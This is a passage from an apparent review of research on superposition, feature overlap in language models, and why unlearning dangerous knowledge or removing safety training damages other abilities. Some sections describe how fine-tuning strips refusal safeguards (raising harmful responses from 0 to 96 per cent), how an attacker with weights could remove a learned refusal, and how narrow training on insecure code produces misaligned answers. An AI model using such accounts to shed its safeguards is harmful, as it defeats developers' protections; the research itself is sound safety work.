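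In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline looked for such overlap in the embedding matrices of language models, which hold one learned vector for each token. They defined 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, each as the average difference between the vectors in ten pairs of antonyms. They compared the positions of 301 words on these scales with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale.

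The scales themselves overlapped. In the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, many pairs were almost perpendicular, with cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. Crowding doesn't require overlaps this large, since in a layer of more than 1,000 dimensions it never forces the typical overlap above about 0.03. Scales that people treated as related also tended to have larger cosines in the model, with a correlation of 0.76.

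Kozlowski and colleagues measured side effects by pushing a word's vector along one scale and asking the model about another. For example, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to associate winter with "kind" than with "cruel". The side effects grew in proportion to the cosine between the two scales. They averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest Gemma model, and were smaller but still substantial in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models.

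The match with human ratings favours the shared-content view. The proportionality between side effects and cosine is not evidence for it, because any overlap would produce the same pattern, whatever its cause. The effects are weaker in larger models, as the capacity view would predict, but those models differ in much more than width.

If the overlap carries meaning, removing it should make the representation worse. Earlier researchers had reduced side effects by whitening, a transformation that makes the word vectors vary equally in all directions. When Kozlowski and colleagues applied it, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20 per cent. Separating the scales therefore removes some of the model's information about how people use words, and this loss is not caused by limited capacity.

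Three dimensions captured between 40 and 55 per cent of the variation across all 28 scales, compared with 11 per cent if the scales had been unrelated. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that safe–unsafe may lie in the same small subspace as scales like kind–cruel. They find this encouraging for auditing, because auditors would have fewer directions to monitor. It is less encouraging for steering, because pushing the model towards "safe" would also change its judgements of kindness.

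Training can have similar side effects on safety dispositions. Shi and colleagues review work by Minegishi and colleagues on why narrow training, such as on insecure code, can make a model misbehave in other ways. Minegishi and colleagues argue that strengthening one feature also strengthens features whose directions overlap with it. They removed the half of a mixture of secure and insecure examples that lay closest to toxic features. The number of misaligned answers from a small Gemma model fell from 87 to 57, a larger improvement than from removing the same number of examples at random.

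### When interference helps

In the toy models of the previous section, interference was mostly noise for the ReLU to filter out. But if two features usually occur together, interference from one will often correctly indicate that the other is present, which could lead training to produce overlaps that follow meaning.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage. The directions for "December" and "Christmas" partly aligned, so "December" added to the "Christmas" output when both words were present. In passages that mentioned every month, the months' contributions to that output almost cancelled out, which prevented the autoencoder from falsely detecting "Christmas".

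The word "Beatles" was too rare to get a nearly independent dimension. When it was the only word in the input, the network recovered almost none of its signal. In real passages, the network accounted for more than half of the word's variance, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the passages that contained it. Removing those other words from the network would therefore also damage the reconstruction of "Beatles", even if the edit left the word's own direction unchanged.

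The arithmetic is simplest in a linear version of the network. Suppose the features vary together so closely that m independent patterns account for all their variation, where m is the number of hidden dimensions. The signal that feature i receives from all the other features is then

(1 − |w_i|²) f_i

where w_i is the feature's direction and f_i is its value, measured from its average. If |w_i|² is 0.4, the feature itself supplies 40 per cent of its reconstructed value and the others supply the remaining 60 per cent. Interference here is exactly the right size to fill the gap.

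This kind of sharing also works with smaller weights. If each of d features has a direction of length 1, the squared weights add up to d, whereas in the linear solution they add up to only m, the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, this is a tenfold reduction. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore encourages related features to overlap.

However, capacity pressure still influences how much features overlap, even though relatedness influences which ones do. With 200 hidden dimensions, the words formed distinct clusters by meaning. With 800, the clusters were weaker, although weight decay brought them back. In a smaller experiment with 12 artificial months, the network arranged the months in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and in opposed pairs when it had between six and ten. With 12 dimensions, every month had its own perpendicular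 direction. The networks of Elhage and colleagues also separated correlated features when there was room.

Rare features may be the last to separate. As Prieto and colleagues widened the network, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular, while those for the less common Roman numerals still overlapped. Even words that the network reconstructed badly lay among words of similar meaning. If language models behave the same way, rare knowledge about dangerous pathogens may rely mostly on directions shared with the rest of biology, which would make it hard to remove separately.

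Prieto and colleagues also describe a kind of sharing that doesn't depend on capacity. They trained a network to give the compass direction from one American city to another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so there were no correlations between cities to exploit. The network still learned the cities' coordinates, because the task needs them. When they kept only the directions that encoded the coordinates, accuracy was 93 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for the intact network. When they removed those directions, accuracy fell to 22 per cent, not far above the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. An edit that erased longitude would damage the network's knowledge of every city, however wide the network was.

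### Shared neurons by accident

Features can share a neuron even when there are neurons to spare. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity. Their earlier report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, gives the example of a neuron whose random starting weights make it the best available detector of both dogs and airplanes. Training then strengthens both connections.

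They demonstrate this in an autoencoder with n features and at least as many neurons, in which only one feature is present at a time. Training for accurate reconstruction increases each weight in proportion to its size, while a penalty on activity reduces every weight by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until each feature depends on a single neuron, usually the one it was most strongly connected to at the start.

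With n features and m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting with their largest weights on the same neuron. In half of these cases, the weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and at least one is pushed off the neuron. In the other half, the weights have opposite signs, as with viruses and football in the first section, and the ReLU separates the features, so nothing pushes either one off. Since there are about n²/2 pairs of features, about n²/(4m) neurons end up representing two features.

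Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons roughly confirmed this formula. It gives 64 shared neurons in the narrowest network and four in the widest, which has 16 neurons per feature. The expected number halves each time the width doubles, so reducing it to one takes about 16,000 neurons, whereas the ordinary capacity argument implies that 256 would be enough.

Such accidents would damage unrelated abilities, and different ones in each training run. The damage would therefore look much like what the capacity view predicts, even though scarce capacity does not contribute to it.

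Nobody knows how often this happens in real models. A reader of Lecomte and colleagues' report objected that sharing does no harm in this network because the features never occur together, and predicted that sharing would be much rarer if they did. The researchers agreed that this could matter but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. They also acknowledged that their penalty on activity is uncommon in real training, though noise in the neurons can have the same effect. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much accident, rotation and capacity pressure each contribute to polysemantic neurons in a trained model.

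### Knowledge with two uses

The shared-content view is most persuasive about dual-use knowledge. Besides the vaccine research mentioned earlier, Ronchetti points out that checking that a software patch works relies on the same foundations as writing an attack, and that modelling a civilian reactor uses much of the physics of weapons. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) makes the same point about biology, where dangerous and benign knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so neither a keyword filter nor a crude cut to the model's representations can separate them.

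Barez and colleagues add that a model may rebuild a deleted capability by recombining harmless knowledge it still has. A developer who deletes only the steps of a particular synthesis may leave the model able to work them out. Deleting everything the model could use to work them out would also remove much ordinary chemistry. Fully removing the capability would therefore do some damage to any model.

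Some evidence suggests that the overlap is smaller than this argument implies. *CRISP* (2025) describes an unlearning method that uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many directions, only a few of them active at once. The method sorts these directions into harmful, benign and shared. In two small language models, the benign directions covered subjects such as anatomy, surgery, clinical research and chemical processes. The shared ones mostly concerned formatting, document structure and general terminology rather than biological facts.

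If dangerous and legitimate biology used the same facts, we would expect some of those facts to appear among the shared directions. But orthopaedic surgery has little in common with virology, so these results suggest that models can separate dangerous biology from biology in general, which is much easier than separating it from what a vaccine researcher needs. The distance between subjects does seem to matter. Wybitul and colleagues found that unlearning biology damaged neighbouring subjects more than distant ones, although training that separated the subjects generally reduced the damage.

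### A small mechanism on top of intact capabilities

The separable-safeguards view concerns a model's dispositions rather than its knowledge. It developed from the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises as the claim that alignment training mainly changes the style of a model's output, not its core capabilities. A safety-specific version of the hypothesis attributes improvements in safety to small changes in the directions that govern the model's decisions.

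One reason to believe this is that refusal requires little new learning, as the first section explained. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites research that treats safety training as teaching an implicit yes-or-no classification, which needs only a small fraction of the neurons. It also cites Arditi and colleagues' finding that a single direction can control refusal.

The decision also comes early in the answer. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), safety training mainly changes the first few tokens, and the difference between the trained model and the original fades as the answer gets longer. This would be expected if the training took the easiest route. Once a reply has begun with an apology, even the original model will probably continue with a refusal, so there is little need for training to change the later tokens.

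Another argument relies on a theoretical result by Ji and colleagues, described in *Beyond Safe Data*, that further training undermines what a model learned from a dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. Developers use far less data for alignment than for pretraining, so further training should undo the alignment long before it does comparable harm to the capabilities.

If this is right, anyone with access to a model's weights can quickly remove its safeguards and keep its abilities. Adding safeguards would also be easy, so the alignment tax would be small, and restoring them after removal may be just as easy. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), fine-tuning raised a model's rate of harmful responses from 0 to 96 per cent, and a simple component extracted from the earlier alignment could restore safety without further training.

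But a small mechanism isn't necessarily separate. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) identifies a limited set of "safety neurons" but attributes the alignment tax to their overlap with the neurons behind helpfulness. Refusal may also be unusually easy to separate. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts that some refusal behaviour is modular but denies that this makes safety as a whole an added filter. Honesty, for example, affects the content of the whole answer and isn't just a decision at the start.

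The safeguard also depends on the model's capabilities. A model can't refuse a request about a dangerous pathogen unless it recognises what the request is about. Unlearning knowledge of the pathogen could therefore make the model worse at deciding what to refuse, even though removing the refusal may leave that knowledge intact. Barez and colleagues list preserving safety features during unlearning among the field's open challenges.

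### Where the predictions conflict

The table gives each view in a fairly pure form.

| View | Where damage falls | What more width does | Is safety cheap to remove or add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Mostly on unrelated skills, especially those that rarely occur alongside the target | Reduces the damage, which should largely disappear once every useful feature has its own dimension | No, if safety features share crowded dimensions with capabilities |
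| Shared content | On related skills, and on much the same ones in every training run | Little, where the skills use the same facts | Dangerous knowledge is costly to remove; the cost of a disposition depends on what it is related to |
| Separable safeguards | On the safeguard itself, with little effect on capabilities | Little | Yes, both |

The capacity and separable-safeguards views conflict over whether removing refusal should damage a model's ordinary abilities. It should if refusal shares crowded dimensions with those abilities, but not if refusal is a separate mechanism. In the toy models, however, a sufficiently important feature can also have a dimension to itself. Removing refusal with little damage to other abilities would therefore count against the claim that refusal is entangled, but it wouldn't show that language models have spare capacity or that their rarer features are well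 separated.

Limited capacity and shared content are harder to tell apart, because correlated features in a crowded network produce a mixture of the two patterns. Damage to related skills doesn't rule out capacity pressure, as the experiments with common words show. One would need to measure that damage in progressively wider networks. If it persisted at every width, shared content would be the likely cause, and if it shrank, capacity pressure was probably contributing. Damage to unrelated skills suggests either capacity pressure or accident. Accident would be the better explanation if the damage continued in networks with more neurons than useful features.

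The shared-content and separable-safeguards views can both be true, since one is mainly about knowledge and the other about dispositions. *Mark, Don't Erase* proposes a method that relies on this combination. It leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model and trains it to answer a question when a special marker is present and refuse the same question otherwise. The developer avoids having to separate dangerous biology from useful biology, but the protection then depends on a learned refusal. If the separable-safeguards view is right, an attacker who can retrain the model could easily remove that refusal and regain access to the knowledge.

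## Are large language models short of room?

Capacity pressure can only do harm in a model that is short of capacity. Nobody can count the features of a large language model, so evidence about whether it is short of capacity has to be indirect. This evidence concerns both the residual stream, which carries information between layers, and the MLP neurons, which compute new features from it. The residual stream very probably holds more features than it has dimensions. A dispute arose in the autumn of 2026 over whether the neurons are overcrowded too.

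### Token vectors at the output

The last matrix of a language model, the language-model head, has a known list of things to represent, because it holds one vector for each token the model can produce. A model may have more than fifty thousand tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so these vectors can't all be perpendicular. The model could still avoid crowding by shrinking the vectors of rare tokens almost to nothing, which would in effect leave those tokens out.

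Liu, Liu and Gore looked for signs of which of these happens in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). They gave the features in Elhage and colleagues' autoencoder different frequencies and used weight decay to control how much the features overlapped. With strong weight decay, the network represented only the most frequent features ("weak superposition"). With a modified penalty that pulls every direction towards length 1, it represented all the features in overlapping directions ("strong superposition").

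The loss falls with width at different rates in the two cases. Let m be the width, and suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to 1/i^α. When the network leaves features out, the loss depends on how often those features occur and falls as 1/m^(α−1) if α is above 1. When the network represents every feature, the loss comes from interference. Squared overlaps fall as 1/m, so the loss does too, unless α is above about 1.5.

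For tokens in natural language, α is close to 1. Leaving tokens out would therefore make the loss fall very slowly as models widen, whereas interference would make it fall as 1/m. Liu and colleagues fitted the losses of four families of open models (about 100 million to 70 billion parameters) and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. The fit includes a constant for loss that no increase in size would remove, such as the uncertainty in language itself. At this exponent, doubling the width removes about 47 per cent of the rest of the loss.

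These results are good evidence of strong superposition in the head, but weaker evidence that the models lack width. Wider models also tend to have more layers, and Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss from processing in those layers shrinks at a similar rate. They also found that the squared overlaps between token vectors fall roughly as 1/m, but random directions would give the same result. As Shi and colleagues point out, the measurements don't identify what causes the loss in the rest of the network. Tokens are also much simpler to represent than knowledge of how a virus spreads.

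The toy model also suggests that crowding affects the rarest features most. About m²/2 features kept their overlaps close to the minimum, while the rarer ones overlapped more. For a width of m = 4,096, m²/2 is about 8.4 million, far more than the number of tokens in a vocabulary. If a model represents more than that many abstract features, the rarest will overlap most, and detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens is presumably among them.

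### Counting features inside a model

Other layers have no list of features, so researchers have to estimate one. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, do this with a sparse autoencoder. They calculate the share p_i of the total activation that each of its directions has across many inputs. The number of "effective features" F, and the number per neuron ψ, are then

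F = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

ψ = F/N

where N is the number of neurons or dimensions in the layer. Four directions with equal shares count as four effective features. If one has 97 per cent of the activation and the others have 1 per cent each, they count as only 1.2. A value of ψ above 1 means superposition under this definition.

Bereska and colleagues applied the measure to Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. In an early MLP layer, about 21,000 of the autoencoder's directions were active. The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features for this layer, while its chart peaks at about 10,000, or 20 times their count of the neurons. Even the lower figure would mean about 11 features per neuron.

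This number depends on the autoencoder, so it may not mean that the network is severely crowded. A larger autoencoder may split one feature into several, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare networks rather than as a literal count. More worryingly, Shi and colleagues cite a finding that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The measure also gives little weight to rare features, so it can't show how crowded rare and dangerous knowledge is.

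Limited room doesn't always make features share directions. Bereska and colleagues also compressed small transformers that reverse or sort sequences. As the dimensions shrank, ψ rose to about 1 and stopped there. With further compression, the networks lost features and eventually failed at the task, probably because these tasks use their features on almost every input, so interference would be constant. A language model short of room might also lose some abilities instead of storing them in overlapping directions.

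They also trained small image classifiers to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that such training should reduce superposition. It did when the task was hard for the network's size, and the number of effective features fell by up to 60 per cent in some networks that had to distinguish ten classes. With only two classes, the number rose to as much as double. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, whereas those with 512 gained them even with ten classes.

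Bereska and colleagues call these the scarcity and abundance regimes. A network becomes robust by adding features if it has spare capacity and by losing some if it doesn't. Running the same comparison in a language model would test capacity pressure fairly directly, since robustness is much more like a safety disposition than anything in the toy autoencoders. But Bereska and colleagues studied small classifiers of digits, clothes and simple photographs, and they suggest that very large models may escape capacity constraints entirely.

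In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues looked for pairs of sparse-autoencoder features that have unrelated meanings but interfere strongly, and found that such patterns recur in models with different architectures and training. If overlap came only from packing features wherever they fit, each model should have its own accidental pairings. This happened in the toy networks of Olah and colleagues, where accidental interference differed completely between two starting points. The recurrence in language models suggests that something in the training data determines which features overlap, even where people see no connection. It doesn't show that the models are short of room, because the same associations could produce overlap in a wide network.

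### One job per neuron

The idea that models are short of neurons began with neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023) gives two examples. One is the cat-and-car neuron mentioned in the first section, from the image classifier InceptionV1. The other, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The evidence was mixed even then, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes early layers that combine neurons to represent many features, but middle layers with neurons that seem to have one feature each.

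In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, misread the classic evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. After he retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, 99 to 100 per cent of them were. The size and the training data stayed the same, so a simple shortage of neurons can't explain why the original ones were hard to interpret.

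Cammarata also reconsiders a circuit he and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature appeared to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, and they concluded that the network was storing it there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published example.

He trained the improved network at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. The small versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where the larger versions had a neuron for each of several kinds, but they didn't combine unrelated things. This is still a form of capacity pressure, but it has the consequences that the shared-content view predicts. If a small language model had one neuron for both dangerous and harmless viruses, removing it would damage knowledge of both but not knowledge of football. A larger model might have separate neurons for the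 two kinds of virus.

In language models, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Some neurons look odd until you see how they developed. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself".

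The 90 per cent figure depends on judgement, as Cammarata acknowledges. Including weaker activations brings in more related topics, and someone has to decide what counts as one job. People are also good at finding themes. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the examples that most strongly activated a random direction formed a coherent pattern about as often as those for a real neuron.

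*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, therefore sets a harder test, in which a short description of a neuron has to predict its behaviour. Using the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When a neuron was ablated, simulating its strong activations from its description repaired 73 per cent of the damage that a simulation could at most repair. Most neurons had either a single function or one that mattered far more than the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

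They also measured how many neurons the model needs at once. Their model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks. When they kept the strongest 7.8 per cent of activations in the chosen blocks and set the rest to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder directions do.

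Superposition works best when few features are present at once, so sparse activity is not evidence against it. The evidence about what each neuron does is more relevant, because it helps show whether unrelated features share neurons.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, looks like a random mixture of hacking and scripture when judged by its inputs, but its single function is to add the token "John". That token completes both the name of John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and that of the evangelist credited with the fourth Gospel.

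Even a neuron that represents a single concept can entangle two pieces of knowledge. Deleting the "John" neuron to make a model worse at cracking passwords could also weaken its knowledge of the Bible. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent concepts related to the fact. A model can store more facts than it has neurons if each fact uses several neurons and each neuron serves many facts. Removing one fact without damaging others would then be difficult, even if each neuron were easy to understand.

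### How the numbers change with size

The 7.8 per cent comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In all four families of models without a router, the share of neurons kept fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. The number of neurons kept nevertheless rose.

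| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Increase in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

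The post's title claims more than these measurements can support. The measurements show how much of a model is in use at once, not whether each neuron has one meaning. A test of Cammarata's 90 per cent figure is planned, but inneratom-ai has not yet published it.

The 7.8 per cent figure is open to doubt. Tigges and colleagues left out a block of neurons that processes every token. With that block included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons, and ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens into groups of similar ones. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

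The rising number doesn't by itself show that larger models are more crowded, because their residual streams are also wider. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and a stream of 640 dimensions, and the largest has 62 layers and a stream of 5,376. The average layer uses about 1.2 neurons per dimension in the small model and 0.9 in the large one. Across all layers, the total is about 22 neurons per dimension in the small model and 53 in the large one. Whether crowding falls or rises with size therefore depends on how long the neurons' contributions stay in the stream and how many of them repeat one another.

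### Computing with too few neurons

Storing features and computing them are different problems, as the second section noted, and a network could have too few neurons for the computations it needs. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, worked out how such a network could still do them. The main task they study is detecting every pair of features that can occur together. If x and y are each 0 or 1, a neuron can detect the pair by computing ReLU(x + y − 1). With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features require 499,500 neurons.

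Alternatively, each neuron can read a random set of features and respond when at least two of them are present. One neuron might read "viruses", "transmission", "football" and "opera", among others. A later layer detects whether a text is about both viruses and transmission by averaging all the neurons that read both. If the text is about viruses and football, only the few of those neurons that also read football will respond, so the average stays close to zero.

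For a fixed error and a fixed number of features present at once, the number of neurons this requires grows roughly as the square root of the total number of features, even when the features overlap. The number of pairs grows as the square of that total. However, these results apply to very large networks. For the version where each feature has its own dimension, Shi and colleagues calculate that a logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features.

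The errors also build up if a network does this across successive layers. Hänni and colleagues alternate the computing layers with layers that correct the errors, which doubles the depth.

This theory shows what networks could do, but training may not find the same solution. Shi and colleagues review three studies of small networks trained to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The first appeared to show that training produces computation in superposition. The second found that the advantage came from an accidental mixing of the inputs in the target and disappeared without it. In the third, a network trained with the usual squared error computed half the functions and dropped the rest. Training with the fourth power of the error, which punishes large mistakes more heavily, made the network share its neurons among all 100 functions, with each neuron serving 10 to 12 of them.

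Language models use a different loss, so this doesn't settle how they compute. But if they mostly worked like Hänni and colleagues' construction, their neurons would respond to large numbers of unrelated pairs. The findings of Tigges and colleagues and of Shone and Dunlap suggest that most neurons don't.

Linsefors (2026) takes an intermediate position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, arguing that a well-trained model close to full capacity probably has something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors reasons that superposition in both places would create too much noise from interference, that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Linsefors also cites evidence that when a model's weights were split into separate components, the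 MLP blocks had fewer active components than neurons.

This position fits the evidence on neurons well. The need for compression clearly differs in the small models of Wybitul and colleagues from the first section, where 65,536 neurons in 16 layers all write to the same 1,024 numbers. But Linsefors assumes that the model is close to full capacity, and a model with room to spare would not need compression anywhere.

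### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

Much of the dispute is about neurons, but the capacity argument is mostly about directions in the residual stream. Evidence that individual neurons each represent a single feature doesn't show that those directions are well separated, and if anything suggests that they aren't.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Even if every neuron in Wybitul and colleagues' models had exactly one meaning, different from all the others, a single layer would write 4,096 features into a stream of 1,024 dimensions. Some of the features' directions would have to overlap, so superposition in the residual stream would be unavoidable.

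Real neurons probably repeat one another to some extent, which reduces the number of distinct features. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers, so later layers may reuse the same directions instead of adding new ones. But two features that overlap in one layer will then probably overlap in many others, which leaves fewer chances for the model to separate them.

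*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) makes the same point about any set of features, however well chosen. The model still has to write them to the narrow stream and read them back, so unrelated features can develop strong connections that are useless or harmful. In an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found that many connections between features went unused over millions of tokens. They suspected interference but hadn't tested for it.

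None of this shows that the overlaps are large. The packing bound requires a typical cosine of only about 0.03 between pairs of the 65,536 output vectors. Serious damage would more plausibly come from unusually close pairs, which counting neurons or features doesn't reveal.

Even the cosine may be a poor guide to damage. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that produces four different behaviours at different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. If a feature were simply a direction, applying its vector more strongly would give more of the same feature, and adding two vectors would give both features. Hewitt trained these vectors to have such effects, so they may be unusual. But they show that later layers can respond to a direction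 in ways that its angle to other directions doesn't predict, so researchers have to measure the damage from an edit directly.

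## Does overlap cause the damage when knowledge is unlearned?

The third link in the capacity argument is that overlap causes damage, and there is now fairly direct evidence of this for unlearning. Models that represent biology more separately from other subjects are damaged less when researchers remove their knowledge of biology. It is much less clear that a shortage of capacity causes the overlap.

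### How gradient ascent spills over

Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss on a batch of text, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this for each batch. Gradient ascent on the forget set moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss, so the model gives those texts a lower and lower probability. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the loss can rise without limit.

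A single layer is enough to show how this harms other knowledge. Suppose the layer multiplies its input activation h by a matrix W. One step of gradient ascent on a forget-set text with activation h_f changes the matrix by

ΔW = η g h_fᵀ

where g is the direction in which the layer's output must move to raise the loss, and η sets the size of the step. For another text, with activation h_r, the same step changes the layer's output by

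ΔW h_r = η g (h_f · h_r)

The other text's output moves in the same direction as the target's, by an amount proportional to the overlap between their activations. If the activations are perpendicular, the step has no effect on the other text at this layer. If they are equally long and their cosine is 0.1, the other text's output moves a tenth as far.

The activations for two texts usually overlap more than the feature directions for their topics do. A text about viruses and a text about football may both be in English, written like an encyclopedia and full of dates. Their activations share those features even if the virus and football directions are perpendicular. An unlearning step aimed at viruses can therefore harm knowledge of football even in a network with plenty of spare capacity.

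Developers usually add a retain term, which is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. Barez and colleagues present such terms as a remedy for gradient ascent's tendency to damage unrelated knowledge. When an ascent step raises the loss on retain-set texts, the retain term adjusts the weights to lower it again. But it can't correct damage to an ability that the model doesn't need for any retain-set text. Overlap also makes the correction harder, because a step that restores the retained output partly restores the forgotten one.

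Wybitul and colleagues used a weighted version of gradient ascent, which minimises

loss = L_retain − λ L_forget

where λ sets the strength of the forgetting. L_forget gives more weight to tokens that the model predicts confidently. At their setting, a token with a probability of one in a thousand counts about half as much as one the model is almost certain of. This concentrates the forgetting on what the model knows best.

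### How RMU spills over

RMU changes the activations that a text produces and affects the model's predictions only indirectly. The developer chooses a layer and a random direction u, then minimises

loss = |h(forget) − s u|² + a |h(retain) − h₀(retain)|²

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer and h₀ is the original model's activation there. The number s sets how far to push forget-set activations, and a sets how strongly to hold the others in place. Wybitul and colleagues applied this loss at one layer and changed only the MLP weights of that layer and the two before it. For a forget-set text, the later layers receive mostly noise, so the model predicts the text badly. For other texts, the later layers should receive the same activations as before.

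To do this, the changed layers must in effect learn a detector for forget-set text and add a large vector whenever it responds. A text about vaccine trials may share enough features with the forget set to trigger the detector partly, and because the added vector is long, even a weak response could disrupt the answer. Training on the retain set reduces these false responses, but only for the kinds of text it contains. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that much of RMU's effect comes from noise that the model adds when it detects a harmful context, so the knowledge itself may survive.

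### Six models with different amounts of overlap

Earlier studies of entanglement changed the data or the unlearning method, either of which could affect the damage for reasons other than entanglement. Wybitul and colleagues kept both the same and changed the model. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They used selective gradient masking, which makes a small part of the network specialise in biology, for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of training, depending on the model.

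The researchers chose biology articles, about 3.7 per cent of the tokens, as the material to forget. Articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment formed an adjacent group, which they used only for testing. Everything else was material to retain.

To check that the models differed, they compared each pair of groups using 1,024 test passages. They averaged each passage's final-layer activations into a single vector and scaled it to length 1, so each group became a cloud of points. The Variance Entanglement Score compares the spread within the clouds with the distance between them. Two other standard measures, maximum mean discrepancy and the sliced Wasserstein distance, estimate how much the clouds differ as distributions. On all three measures, biology moved away from the other groups as masking increased, with the largest change between 40 and 60 per cent. The retained and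 adjacent groups also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

The researchers then used three methods to remove biology from each model: weighted gradient ascent, RMU, and weight divergence regularization (WDR), which trains on the retain set while driving the weights away from their old values. They tried four to six settings of each method, with five random seeds per setting. They stopped when a model did slightly worse on biology than one trained without any biology articles, because any further decline would only reflect general harm.

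They compared the models at the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the average loss on biology, which means a model gives the correct token about a third less probability than before. The table shows how much more the loss on other subjects rose in the model without masking than in the most separated models.

| Method | Extra cost to retained subjects | Extra cost to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
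| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear pattern |
| WDR | About 1.3 times, with overlapping errors | Same direction, with overlapping errors |

The result for gradient ascent is the most convincing. RMU's fourfold difference is between two very small numbers, since it did only about a hundredth as much harm to retained subjects as WDR. The model with 20 per cent masking also did about as well under RMU as the most separated models, although its biology was much less separate. WDR's loss contains no biology text, so the model forgets biology because nothing preserves that knowledge as the weights change. This may be why separating biology helped less under WDR.

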